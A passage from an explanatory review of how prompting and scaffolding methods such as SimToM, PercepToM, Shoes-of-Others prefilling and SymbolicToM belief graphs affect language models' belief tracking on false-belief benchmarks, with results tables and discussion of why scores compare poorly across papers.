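# Prompting and scaffolding methods that improve belief tracking in language models

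## What belief tracking is and how it is tested

Belief tracking means keeping a correct record of what each person believes as events unfold and people share information. It is one part of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, desires and intentions to others and use these to predict their behaviour. The classic test is a story that psychologists have used since the 1980s. Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to a box. When Sally comes back, where will she look for her ball?

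Sally will look in the basket, because she did not see the ball being moved. A language model has the whole story as its input, including the part that Sally missed, and its typical error is to answer "in the box", where the ball actually is.

Sally holds a false belief, one that does not match the facts, so a question about it is a false-belief question. If she had stayed and watched, the same question would be a true-belief question, and the right answer would be the box. A test needs both kinds, because a system that always named the first hiding place would get every false-belief question right without tracking anyone's beliefs. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, therefore make both versions from one story. A barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, a coworker swaps it for almond milk, and one sentence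 states whether Noor saw the swap. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, showed a distinct performance gap between true-belief and false-belief questions on these stories.

A first-order belief is a belief about the world, such as Sally's belief about where the ball is. A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose Sally watches through the window while Anne, who has not noticed her, moves the ball from the basket to the box. Sally thinks the ball is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Researchers can ask about more layers, up to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D thinks, and each layer makes the answer harder to work out.

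### Prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning

Prompting means trying to get better answers from a model by changing only the text it is given. For example, a prompt might tell the model to work through the story step by step, and the intermediate reasoning it then writes is called its chain of thought. A scaffold is a fixed procedure around the model, made of several prompts, a stored record or a program. For Sally's story, a scaffold might first have the model delete every event that Sally did not witness, and then have it answer the question from the shortened text. Neither method changes the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine its output. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further, for example on many false-belief stories with their correct answers.

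### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of stories and questions with known answers. Many text benchmarks adapt or extend the Sally-Anne test, according to *MMToM-QA* (2024).

ToMi, from 2019, stays closest to the original. Its stories are generated with random distractors, and its questions cover where the object is, where it was at the start, and first-order and second-order beliefs, as the survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Gandhi and colleagues made BigToM by having GPT-4 fill in 200 story templates, each of which yields 25 conditions, for 5,000 items in all. Some of its questions concern beliefs, and others concern the actions that follow from them. *HI-TOM* (2023) introduced Hi-ToM to test third-order beliefs and beyond. Each story comes with five questions, ranging from the location of an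 object to fourth-order belief, and characters also make deceptive claims in public and in private. OpenToM has 696 longer narratives about characters with personalities and preferences, and its questions cover the characters' attitudes as well as where they think things are.

MMToM-QA contains 600 questions about the beliefs and goals of a person moving around a home. It combines several media, though part of it can be used as text alone. MuMA-ToM has 900 examples in which several people act and talk. FANToM consists of conversations whose participants do not all have the same information, with questions about which participants can answer a given question and which have access to a given piece of information. SimpleToM has 1,147 two-sentence stories about everyday situations, such as a hidden defect in groceries. Each story has three questions, which separate recognising what a person is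 unaware of from predicting and judging what that person does. DynToM follows two characters through five consecutive scenarios and includes questions on how a belief, emotion or intention changed between scenarios.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) gives answer formats and chance levels for several of these sets. For the three sets listed below without a chance level, the table shows the human scores that *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison.

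| Benchmark | Answer options | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| ToMi | 2 | chance 50% |
| BigToM | 2 | chance 50% |
| SimpleToM | 2 | chance 50% |
| OpenToM | 2 or 3 in its original form | chance 50% or 33% |
| DynToM | 7 or 8 | chance about 14% |
| Hi-ToM | 15 | chance about 7% |
| MMToM-QA | multiple choice | humans 82.5% |
| MuMA-ToM | multiple choice | humans 93.5% |
| FANToM | multiple choice in Yi and colleagues' version | humans 87.5% |

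The older test sets have known weaknesses. Gandhi and colleagues criticise ToMi because its stories leave unclear who perceived what and burden the reader's memory in ways that have little to do with belief. Yi and colleagues left ToMi and BigToM out of their experiments because chain-of-thought prompting alone brings models close to the maximum score on both. They write that frontier models now often pass short Sally-Anne tests but still score below people on harder sets.

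### Why scores from different papers rarely compare

The choice of underlying model can matter as much as the prompting or scaffolding method. In tests by Yi and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 41.8% on MuMA-ToM with an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 58.6%. If one team tests a method on GPT-4o and another tests it on Claude Sonnet 4.5, their baselines differ by about 17 points before the method has any effect.

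Two papers that name the same benchmark may not have used the same questions. DynToM contains 78,100 questions, but Saxena and colleagues used only 3,000. ToMi has several versions, including an updated one and a paraphrased one on which models do worse. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) draws on MMToM-QA results that cover only the text part, with letters replacing the names of objects and locations because some of the originals violated common sense. Some teams do use matching test sets. *TimeToM* (2024), for example, used the exact ToMi test set of an earlier method, SimToM, to make the comparison fair.

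Differences in answer options also make scores hard to compare. *OpenToM* (2024) asks models to choose between two or three classes, while Saxena and colleagues use three to six options with a chance level of about 25%, so a score of 45% means something quite different in the two settings. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), removing the options dramatically raised the Hi-ToM scores of DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model (a model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering).

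Results also depend on the scoring method. For their baseline, Saxena and colleagues compute the probability that the model assigns to each option and take the highest, instead of having the model write an answer. This always yields a choice, whereas a model that writes freely may refuse or name no option, and researchers have to decide how to score that. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 questions, 72 of them correctly, and decline the other 20. It scores 72% if refusals count as errors and 90% if researchers drop them. For FANToM, researchers can also report either the average over single questions or the share of conversations for which every answer is right.

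A method's gain is therefore most reliable when measured within one paper, where the same team ran the same model on the same questions with and without the method. Even then, the gain has been shown only for that model and that version of the test.

### What happens inside an unaided model

Some models answer simple belief questions correctly with no scaffold. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how the open-weight model Llama-3-70B-Instruct does this. They wrote a set of very simple stories called CausalToM. In one, Bob grabs an opaque bottle and fills it with beer, then Carla grabs an opaque cup and fills it with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes is in one of the containers. The prompt states that a character forms a belief only by acting or by observing an action, and that the answer is "unknown" where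 a character has no belief.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are roughly words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The later token has a query vector q, each earlier token has a key vector k, and the weight on an earlier token grows with exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector. More information therefore moves from tokens whose keys closely match the query.

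According to Prakash and colleagues, the model first gives each character, object and state a label, called an ordering ID, that depends on its order of appearance and not on the word itself. Bob, the bottle and the beer get the labels "first character", "first object" and "first state", and Carla, the cup and the coffee get the corresponding second labels. The model then binds character, object and state together by copying the labels of Bob and the bottle to the token "beer", where they work as an address next to beer's own label. When the question names Bob and the bottle, the model copies their labels to the last token of the prompt, where they work as a pointer. In a step called the binding lookback, attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the label "first state". A second step, the answer lookback, uses that label to retrieve the word "beer".

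The evidence comes from running the model on two stories, copying its internal activity at one token and one layer from the second run into the first, and seeing how the answer changes. In one experiment, the first story's answer was coffee, the second drink mentioned, and the other story's answer was tea, the first drink mentioned. Copying the last token's activity at layers after 56 made the model answer "tea", because by then the activity encoded the word itself. Copying it at layers between 34 and 52 produced "beer", the first drink in the original story and the answer to neither. At those layers, the researchers had copied a pointer to a position, which is hard to explain if the model simply carries the word forward from the start.

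A sentence about who can see whom adds one more lookup. Given "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the model forms another label at that sentence, the visibility ID, which later tokens use to retrieve information about Carla. The model then treats Bob as knowing what is in the cup. Prakash and colleagues tested this by copying the activations at the visibility sentence from a story in which the character being asked about could see the other character into a story in which he could not. The answer changed from "unknown" to the name of the drink. Copying worked at that sentence in layers 10 to 23 and at the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, it worked only when done at both places, as expected if a pointer and an address have to match. The researchers speculate that the lookup retrieves the observed character's ordering ID.

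CausalToM is a narrow test with two characters and two objects, and each transplant experiment used 80 cases that the model already answered correctly. A character who misses an action in CausalToM has no belief about it, unlike Sally, who has a wrong one. The paper also reports similar steps when the same model answered true-belief and false-belief questions from BigToM, though the information was encoded in different directions of the vector space. It presents this result as preliminary. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct showed the same mechanism on CausalToM.

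Many smaller models cannot do the task reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 72% of the questions correctly when the story included no information about visibility and 31% when it did. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 95% to 72%, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct stayed above 90% in both conditions. Small models seem to lose the most accuracy when they have to work out what follows from who saw what, a step that several of the later methods do for the model.

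### How unaided open models fare on the false-belief task

The widest survey of unaided models is by Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, who ran 41 open-weight models from five families: Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5. They used 12 Sally-Anne-like scenarios in 16 versions each. In one, David stores wine in the garage, Marta moves it to the fridge, and David is either present for the move or out buying snacks. The passage breaks off at "David thinks the wine is in the", and the researchers compute

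log odds = log p(garage) − log p(fridge)

from the probabilities that the model gives to the two continuations. The value should be positive if David was away and negative if he was there.

Fourteen of the 41 models reliably shifted their probabilities with what the character knew. When answers were scored as right or wrong, the models averaged 56.4%, where chance is 50%. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, reached 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. However, in a supplementary run with seven larger models, most of them around 70 billion parameters, all seven responded to the character's knowledge and the best scored only 73.4%.

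The wording of the test mattered too. Asking a direct question raised the average for instruction-tuned models, those with extra training to follow requests, from 59.4% to 62%, but did not improve the best of them. Both models and people gave more false-belief answers to "David thinks the wine is in the" than to "David looks for the wine in the", whether or not David had seen the wine being moved. Trott and colleagues suspect that the verb "thinks" itself suggests the belief is wrong.

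These figures are a lower bound for open models of this generation and don't measure the best current systems, because the survey left out closed models and no model in it wrote any reasoning before its answer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored highest among the larger models, at 73.4%, but it stayed above 90% on CausalToM. The two tests use different stories, and CausalToM's instructions also explain how a character comes to have a belief, which David's story does not. Nobody has tested how much of the difference in scores comes from the instructions, but it is a reason to expect some improvement from better prompts.

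### Why belief tracking bears on honesty

Suppose Anne moves Sally's ball out of the basket while Sally is away, then greets her with "You put the ball in the basket." The sentence is true, but it sends Sally to the wrong place. Non-deception means not causing a listener, through false or selectively true statements, to believe something the speaker thinks is false. To avoid deceiving a listener, a speaker has to predict what the listener will come to believe, which requires tracking what the listener already believes. An assistant that does not track its user's beliefs can mislead the user even when everything it says is true. Recognising a gap in the user's knowledge is also not enough. Saxena and colleagues describe an assistant that correctly registers that its user does not know about a danger. It cannot step in unless it also works out that the user is about to walk into that danger.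 Predicting what a listener will believe is just as useful for deception, a misuse that Prakash and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement. Better belief tracking can therefore help a model avoid misleading its user, but does not guarantee that it will.

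## Perspective-taking prompts since 2023

In early 2023, researchers began to try two general prompting techniques on belief questions. One puts worked examples in the prompt, each with a story, a question and an answer that includes reasoning. The other asks for a chain of thought by ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step". Both had already raised language models' scores on other reasoning problems.

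### Worked examples and "think step by step"

In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Moghaddam and Honey (2023) tested four OpenAI models on 16 short scenarios adapted from material for brain-imaging studies. In one, Sarah puts her high-heeled shoes under her dress on the morning of a school dance and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later leaves them under Sarah's bed. The question is whether Sarah, when she gets ready, assumes her shoes are under her dress. The correct answer is yes, because she doesn't know that her sister took them.

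The models answered every scenario 20 times under each of four prompts: the question alone, the question with the step-by-step instruction, the question after two worked examples, and the question with both. In one worked example, Anne makes lasagna in a blue dish and leaves. Ian then eats the lasagna and refills the dish with spaghetti. The sample answer states what was in the dish when Anne left, then that she was away when Ian changed it, and concludes that she does not think it contains spaghetti.

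GPT-4 got nearly 80% right with the question alone. The step-by-step instruction added 10 points, and combining it with the examples brought accuracy to 100%. With both, GPT-3.5-Turbo rose by 41 points to 91%, and an older model, Davinci-3, rose by 20 points to 83%. Davinci-2, the oldest of the four, did not improve. Human participants averaged 87%, but they had 18 seconds to read a scenario and then saw the question on a new screen, while a model has the scenario in its input when it answers.

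Some of these gains have little to do with beliefs. When asked the bare question, GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly erred by replying that the scenario did not give enough information, which Moghaddam and Honey counted as wrong. A prompt that gets the model to commit to an answer removes such errors even if the model is no better at working out what Sarah believes. Moghaddam and Honey also retested GPT-4 on the four scenarios it had failed and Davinci-3 on the six it had failed, using worked examples that did not concern anyone's state of mind, and accuracy still rose. They conclude that the examples led the models to reason step by step in general, rather than giving them a rule about absent people to copy. That is plausible, but so few scenarios are thin evidence.

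### Ullman's altered stories

In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, released two months before that study, Ullman (2023) objected to the claim that language models had acquired a theory of mind. Michal Kosinski of Stanford University had reported that GPT-3.5 passed classic false-belief stories. In two of those stories, Ullman changed details that affect what a character knows.

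In one story, Sam finds an opaque bag full of popcorn and reads its label, which says "chocolate". In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 answered the original versions correctly, giving a 99% probability that Sam believes the bag is full of chocolate and a 98% probability that John thinks the cat is in the basket. The table shows the results after each change to the stories.

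| Change to the story | Correct belief | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to the wrong belief |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | not chocolate | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her what is in the bag | popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | popcorn | 87% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | box | 97% |
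| Mark phones John to say that he will move the cat | box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | box | 99% |

In every case the model still favoured the answer that fitted the original story. It was less consistent when Ullman asked about the belief indirectly. With the transparent bag, the model gave popcorn a 58% probability when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman initially also reported an error on that sentence, but later traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt. If the model kept a stable record of what Sam knows, its answers should not depend on spacing.

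Ullman argues that failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised products, because a general procedure would handle both. The analogy works only if the altered stories need no skill beyond what the originals test, and they may need more. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps to test different explanations. Their results suggest that models often fail because they miss the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. An overview, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), reports that spelling out such implications resolves many of the errors on Ullman's stories. If so, the models often had more trouble with what Sam could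 see than with what followed from it.

Moghaddam and Honey responded differently to the sceptics, arguing that tests like Ullman's examine only the next word or two, so the model has no chance to reason before it answers.

### Chain of thought on altered stories

Nickel, Schrewe and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Theory of Mind*, tested whether written reasoning improves a model's answers on altered stories. They wrote seven basic false-belief scenarios and up to ten altered versions of each, five of them based on Ullman's changes, for a total of 1,088 questions including controls. Six open models, released in 2023 and 2024, answered them either directly or with a chain of thought. The chain-of-thought prompt contained one example, and the model had to write down the character's current belief after every sentence of the story before answering.

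The table gives average accuracy on the false-belief questions across the six models.

| Version of the story | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.2% | 89.6% | +22.4 |
| A known trickster tells the character something | 36.1% | 61.1% | +25.0 |
| Irrelevant details | 66.7% | 78.6% | +11.9 |
| Question about another character | 71.5% | 77.1% | +5.6 |
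| Transparent container | 38.9% | 43.5% | +4.6 |
| The character filled or labelled the container | 45.9% | 50.4% | +4.5 |
| The character relies on a past pattern | 50.8% | 51.9% | +1.1 |
| The character cannot make use of the label | 35.4% | 27.1% | −8.3 |
| "On" the container instead of "in" it | 32.9% | 24.2% | −8.8 |
| The object changes by itself | 55.7% | 43.6% | −12.1 |
| The character infers the contents from someone's feelings | 37.6% | 25.5% | −12.1 |

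Chain of thought helped most on the unaltered stories and on those with an unreliable informant. It hurt performance when the answer depended on a detail from early in the story. For example, a story might say at the start that Charlie cannot read, and mention only later that he looks at a label. Nickel and colleagues suggest that early details carry less weight once the model has written a series of intermediate steps, but they did not test this directly. The format may also have contributed to the drop, since a model that has to record a belief after each sentence may update it when nothing relevant has happened.

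Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had the best overall score, did not lose accuracy on any of the ten alterations, so the drops in the table's averages come entirely from the other five models. Each class had at most about 14 false-belief questions per model, so the confidence intervals are wide. On transparent containers, Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 42.9% (confidence interval 21.5% to 67.4%) to 57.1% (32.6% to 78.5%), a change that could easily be due to chance.

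Nickel and colleagues also wrote out the correct belief after each sentence, so they could check the reasoning as well as the answer. Correct reasoning correlated with correct answers in all six models, with coefficients between 0.31 and 0.58. When a model failed, it had often made a mistake in an earlier step, so a method that corrects that step should help. They left out models trained to reason because researchers generally cannot control the format of those models' reasoning. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* examines such models.

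### SimToM: filtering the story before asking

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced SimToM, a method aimed at the perspective-taking step. Its name and design come from simulation theory, which holds that people understand another person by first imagining themselves in that person's position and then answering a question about what that person thinks much as they would answer it for themselves. The main rival account holds that people apply many common-sense rules, such as the rule that someone with good eyesight and a clear view will see what is in front of them.

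Wilf and colleagues suspected that models fail on belief questions because they have to take a person's perspective and answer the question in a single step. SimToM uses a separate prompt for each task. The first prompt contains the story and asks which events the character knows about, and the model replies with a shortened story. The second prompt contains only this shortened story, so the model cannot draw on events that the character missed. It tells the model "You are" followed by the character's name, and then asks the question.

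In their example, a woman making a latte fills a cup with steamed whole milk, and a man replaces the milk with oat milk while she isn't looking. She then adds cinnamon without him seeing, and both of them watch the customer receive the drink. The question is which latte the woman believes the customer got.

Given an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt, which contains all of these events, models often answer with the drink the customer really got, oat milk with cinnamon. With SimToM, the reply to the first prompt should leave out the swap and keep the rest: the woman pours whole milk and adds cinnamon, and the customer receives the drink. The second prompt then presents this story, which doesn't mention oat milk, and the model correctly answers "whole milk with cinnamon". If the question were about the man, the first reply would have to keep the swap and leave out the cinnamon.

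Wilf and colleagues used more detailed prompts than this. For ToMi, they added three rules: characters know about everything they do; they know about everything that happens in the room they are in, including when someone moves an object; and once they leave a room, they know nothing about what happens there until they return. For BigToM, the prompt told the model that the story contained an unexpected event and had it check whether the character noticed. If not, the model was to keep only the part of the story before that event. Both prompts therefore give the model a good deal of information about how the benchmark's stories work. The ToMi rules also look more like the rival theory than like simulation, though Wilf and colleagues take no side in that debate.

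### What SimToM gained in 2023

The researchers drew 1,000 questions from ToMi, 100 from each of ten types, and used 200 questions of each BigToM type. The table gives accuracy on false-belief questions. Some Llama scores are well below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because these models often declined to answer.

| Model | BigToM, unaided | BigToM, chain of thought | BigToM, SimToM | ToMi, unaided | ToMi, chain of thought | ToMi, SimToM |
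|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b-chat | 47.5% | 31.5% | 70.5% | 28.25% | 24.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama2-13b-chat | 41.25% | 52.25% | 61.75% | 39.25% | 16.5% | 35.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.0% | 56.25% | 70.5% | 67.25% | 34.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4 | 89.0% | 93.25% | 92.0% | 25.5% | 74.25% | 87.75% |

SimToM's largest gain over an unaided model was on ToMi, where it raised GPT-4's score from 25.5% to 87.75%. GPT-4's unaided score was so low because it got only 2% of the first-order questions right, compared with 95% using SimToM. On BigToM, GPT-4 did slightly worse with SimToM than with chain of thought, but it had little room to improve, and Wilf and colleagues point out that GPT-4 had also generated BigToM. Llama2-13b-chat did worse on ToMi with SimToM than without it.

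SimToM was also less useful for second-order beliefs. On second-order false-belief questions from ToMi, GPT-4 scored 80.5% with SimToM and 85.5% with chain of thought. A likely reason is that SimToM filters the story for only one character's perspective. Suppose the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look for the ball. Anne saw everything, so the filter removes nothing, and the model still has to work out what Sally missed.

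At least for GPT-3.5-Turbo, some of SimToM's gain on ToMi may come only from a preference for the object's old location. SimToM beat chain of thought by 47 points on false-belief questions (81.0% against 34.0%) but trailed it by 26.5 points on true-belief questions (51.0% against 77.5%), so its average lead was only about 10 points. A preference for the old location explains GPT-4's gain less well. GPT-4's true-belief accuracy fell from 90.75% unaided to 81.75% with SimToM, but its average over both kinds of question rose from about 58% to about 85%.

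These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Yi and colleagues left both benchmarks out of their 2026 experiments because the tests have become too easy for models that use chain of thought.

### Which part of SimToM helps

Wilf and colleagues tested several variants of SimToM with GPT-3.5-Turbo to find the source of the gain. The standard version scored 81.0% on ToMi's false-belief questions.

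One variant used a single prompt to have the model list the events the character knows about and then answer from that list. Accuracy was 58.75%, below the model's unaided 67.25%. The instructions were nearly the same as in the standard version, but the model still had the full story in its input when it answered. Wilf and colleagues observed that the model often reported the true state of the world, as it did with ordinary prompts.

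A control experiment tested whether using any two prompts would improve accuracy. It replaced the filtering step with a generic one, in which the first prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and the second asked for an answer based on it. Accuracy fell to 31.75%, slightly below ordinary chain of thought, so adding a second prompt does not help by itself.

Better filtering improved accuracy. Adding three examples of correctly filtered ToMi stories to the first prompt raised accuracy to 85.5%, and a similar change raised accuracy on BigToM from 70.5% to 90.5%. The researchers also ran an oracle test, which supplies one step of a method correctly to see how much error remains. Four paid annotators filtered a sample of the stories by hand, and GPT-3.5-Turbo answered from their versions with 96% accuracy on both benchmarks. SimToM had fallen 19 points short of a perfect score on ToMi, so about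 15 of those points were due to poor filtering and 4 to the answering step.

In an appendix, Wilf and colleagues report the effect of adding the three ToMi rules about who knows what to an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. False-belief accuracy rose from 34.0% to 78.75%, about two points below SimToM, so most of SimToM's 47-point lead on these questions disappears when both prompts contain the rules. Averaged over all question types, the rules raised chain-of-thought accuracy only from 64.1% to 66.6%, compared with 72.8% for SimToM. Wilf and colleagues conclude that the rules do not inflate SimToM's advantage, which is roughly right for the overall average but not for false belief.

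This also weakens the case that the model needs two prompts. Chain of thought with the rules did better on false belief than the single-prompt version of SimToM, although both worked from the full story in a single prompt. SimToM's advantage over chain of thought with the rules was mostly on simple questions about where the object is or was at the start (100% versus 79.5% correct).

### When the story does not say what a person knows

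In ToMi and BigToM, the narrator tells the reader everything, so the model can recover a character's perspective by deleting sentences. In real situations, what someone knows or thinks is often unstated, and the model has to infer it. Wilf and colleagues studied this problem with 30 questions hand-picked from CosmosQA, a set of questions about everyday texts such as blog posts.

In one post, the writer wonders why someone they are romantically interested in has not returned a message. When GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote that person's perspective, it suggested that the person might have had other priorities, such as schoolwork. The post had mentioned studying only in passing, and this guess was the key to the correct answer. In other cases the model made things up, and once it wrote a detailed perspective around a premise that appeared nowhere in the text.

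This kind of invention is especially risky in SimToM because the second prompt contains only the filtered version. If the first step adds something false, the model can't check it against the original text. Wilf and colleagues gave no accuracy figure for the 30 questions, so it is unclear how often this happened.

### PercepToM: first work out who perceived what

*Perceptions to Beliefs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examines the filtering step more closely. It distinguishes perception inference, working out who saw or heard each event, from perception-to-belief inference, working out what those people believe as a result. In Sally's story, a reader uses the first to work out that Sally did not see Anne move the ball, and the second to conclude that she still thinks it is in the basket.

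To test the two separately, Jung and colleagues labelled which characters perceived each sentence in a sample of ToMi stories and each utterance in a set of FANToM conversations. For ToMi, they took the labels from SymbolicToM, an earlier program that tracks who witnesses each event, and corrected its mistakes. They then tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

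The models were fairly good at perception inference. On average they named the right perceivers for 78.1% of the sentences in a ToMi story and 92.6% of the utterances in a FANToM conversation. They did about as well in false-belief stories as in true-belief ones, so errors in perception inference could not explain why they did so much worse on false-belief questions.

Next, the researchers told the models which characters perceived what each sentence described and asked the belief questions again. The models still did worse on false belief than on true belief, and most of their scores hardly changed. Even when told that Sally did not see the ball move, a model often answered with the ball's real location. Jung and colleagues describe this as a weakness in inhibitory control, the psychological term for the ability to suppress irrelevant information.

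By contrast, GPT-3.5-Turbo reached 96% in the SimToM oracle test, where people had also supplied the correct perspective. The annotators in that test had deleted the events that the character missed, whereas Jung and colleagues left the whole story in place and added labels. This suggests that models of this generation benefited much more from having the missed events removed than from being told that someone had missed them.

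PercepToM puts this into practice in three steps:

1. The model lists the perceivers of every sentence or utterance.
2. A simple program compares the names and keeps only what the character in question perceived.
3. The model answers the question from the remaining text.

PercepToM differs from SimToM mainly in the second step, where its program only copies text from the original story. In SimToM, the model writes the shortened story itself and can invent an event or leave in one that the character did not perceive. PercepToM also needs no rules written for one kind of story, which Jung and colleagues see as its advantage over SymbolicToM. It can also handle a conversation that someone leaves and later rejoins. If the others tell her what she missed, the program keeps that text because she heard it, and the model can count it as something she knows.

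Jung and colleagues report that PercepToM improved results on both ToMi and FANToM, especially on false belief. The method still depends on its first step, where the model is 78.1% accurate per sentence and so will sometimes get the decisive sentence wrong. If the model wrongly lists Sally among those who saw Anne move the ball, the program keeps that sentence and the answer will probably be wrong. PercepToM also shares SimToM's main restriction, since it can delete what a person missed but cannot add information the text leaves out.

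### Shoes-of-Others: choosing the model's first words

Many questions about other people don't involve anyone missing an event. A listener may need to infer from a conversation what a friend wants or feels, so there is nothing to delete. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for such cases that uses prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. They call it Shoes-of-Others prefilling in the version published in March 2026. The answer begins with "Let's put ourselves in Sally's shoes", using whichever name the question contains, and the model continues with its reasoning and answer.

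The tests used two multiple-choice benchmarks with four options per question, so guessing would score 25%. ToMATO is based on conversations between role-playing language models, and ToMBench on short narratives. Both cover beliefs, intentions, desires, emotions and knowledge. The fairest comparison is with prefilling "Let's think step-by-step", because the two methods then differ only in the prefilled sentence. The table shows average scores on first-order questions.

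| Model | Benchmark | Unaided | "Step-by-step" prefilled | Shoes-of-Others prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ToMATO | 65.5% | 65.1% | 67.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | ToMBench | 49.3% | 48.1% | 52.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ToMATO | 54.9% | 64.0% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | ToMBench | 49.2% | 54.6% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | ToMATO | 81.4% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | ToMBench | 66.0% | 61.3% | 68.0% |

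Shoes-of-Others outperformed the step-by-step prompt in all six comparisons, by 2.5 to 6.7 points. Its gains over the unaided model were large for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and about two or three points for the other models. On belief questions alone, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's score rose from 73.6% to 80.5% on ToMBench but only from 81.7% to 82.2% on ToMATO.

On second-order false beliefs in ToMATO, the sentence about putting oneself in someone's shoes mattered less. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from an unaided 32.8% to 50.6%, but the step-by-step sentence raised it to 51.2%, so this model's gain seems to come from starting to reason at all.

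The sentence's placement also mattered. When Shinoda and colleagues added the same words to the end of the prompt and let the model write its own opening, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 51.6% on ToMATO, below its unaided score. Adding a step-by-step instruction to the prompt lowered the score to 25.6%, about chance level. Scores that low may reflect trouble with the answer format more than poor reasoning about people.

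In a further test with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Shinoda and colleagues replaced the character's name with "others". Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 29.4% on ToMATO and from 63.2% to 43.0% on ToMBench. They take this as evidence that the name guides the model's reasoning. That may be so, but another wording without a name scored 16.2% on ToMATO, well below chance, so some of these answers were probably unusable.

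Shinoda and colleagues propose that the method works by making the model's reasoning more faithful, meaning that the written steps explain the answer. They had GPT-4o mini compare the reasoning from the two prefilled sentences, using only questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered correctly with both. Shoes-of-Others tended to improve accuracy most on the mental states where GPT-4o mini preferred its reasoning. Longer reasoning did not reliably go with higher accuracy. The evidence for the proposed explanation is correlational and relies on one model's judgement of another's reasoning.

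Prefilling works only where the user can set the start of the model's output. OpenAI's models did not allow this, so Shinoda and colleagues could test only the weaker version on them, with the sentence in the prompt. GPT-4o mini scored 77.4% on ToMATO that way, against 77.7% without the sentence. They did not run SimToM. They also did not include stories like the Sally-Anne test, in which an object moves while someone is away, so their results do not show whether Shoes-of-Others would help with those.

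## Belief graphs kept outside the model, 2023

With SimToM and PercepToM, the model works out who knows what from scratch for every question. *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (Sclar, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which appeared some months before SimToM, proposed keeping a lasting record outside the model. Its program, SymbolicToM, reads a story one sentence at a time and maintains belief graphs, networks of entities and relations that each store one person's view of the world. To answer a question, the program selects the right graph and gives the language model only the sentences that graph was built from. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at the Association for Computational Linguistics' conference in July 2023.

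Earlier results suggested that larger models or more examples would probably not be enough. In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) put up to 24 worked examples in GPT-3's prompt, and its largest version answered at most 60% of ToMi's belief questions correctly, compared with 90–100% of the questions about where the object was. In a March 2023 update, they found that GPT-4 did no better on belief questions, scoring 59% without examples. Sclar and colleagues argue that mental states are hard to learn from text because most writing leaves them implicit. They also warn that models trained on template stories pick up the template's patterns, so SymbolicToM involves no training.

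### One graph for each chain of believers

Sclar and colleagues explain the method with a story about celery. Alice and Bob are in a room with a basket and a box. Alice puts celery in the basket and leaves. While she is away, Bob moves the celery to the box.

B with a list of characters denotes a belief. B(Bob) is what Bob believes about the current state of the world, and B(Bob, Alice) is what Bob thinks Alice believes. In general, B(p1, p2, …, pk) is what p1 thinks p2 thinks, and so on down to pk, and k is the order of the belief. The user chooses a maximum depth m.

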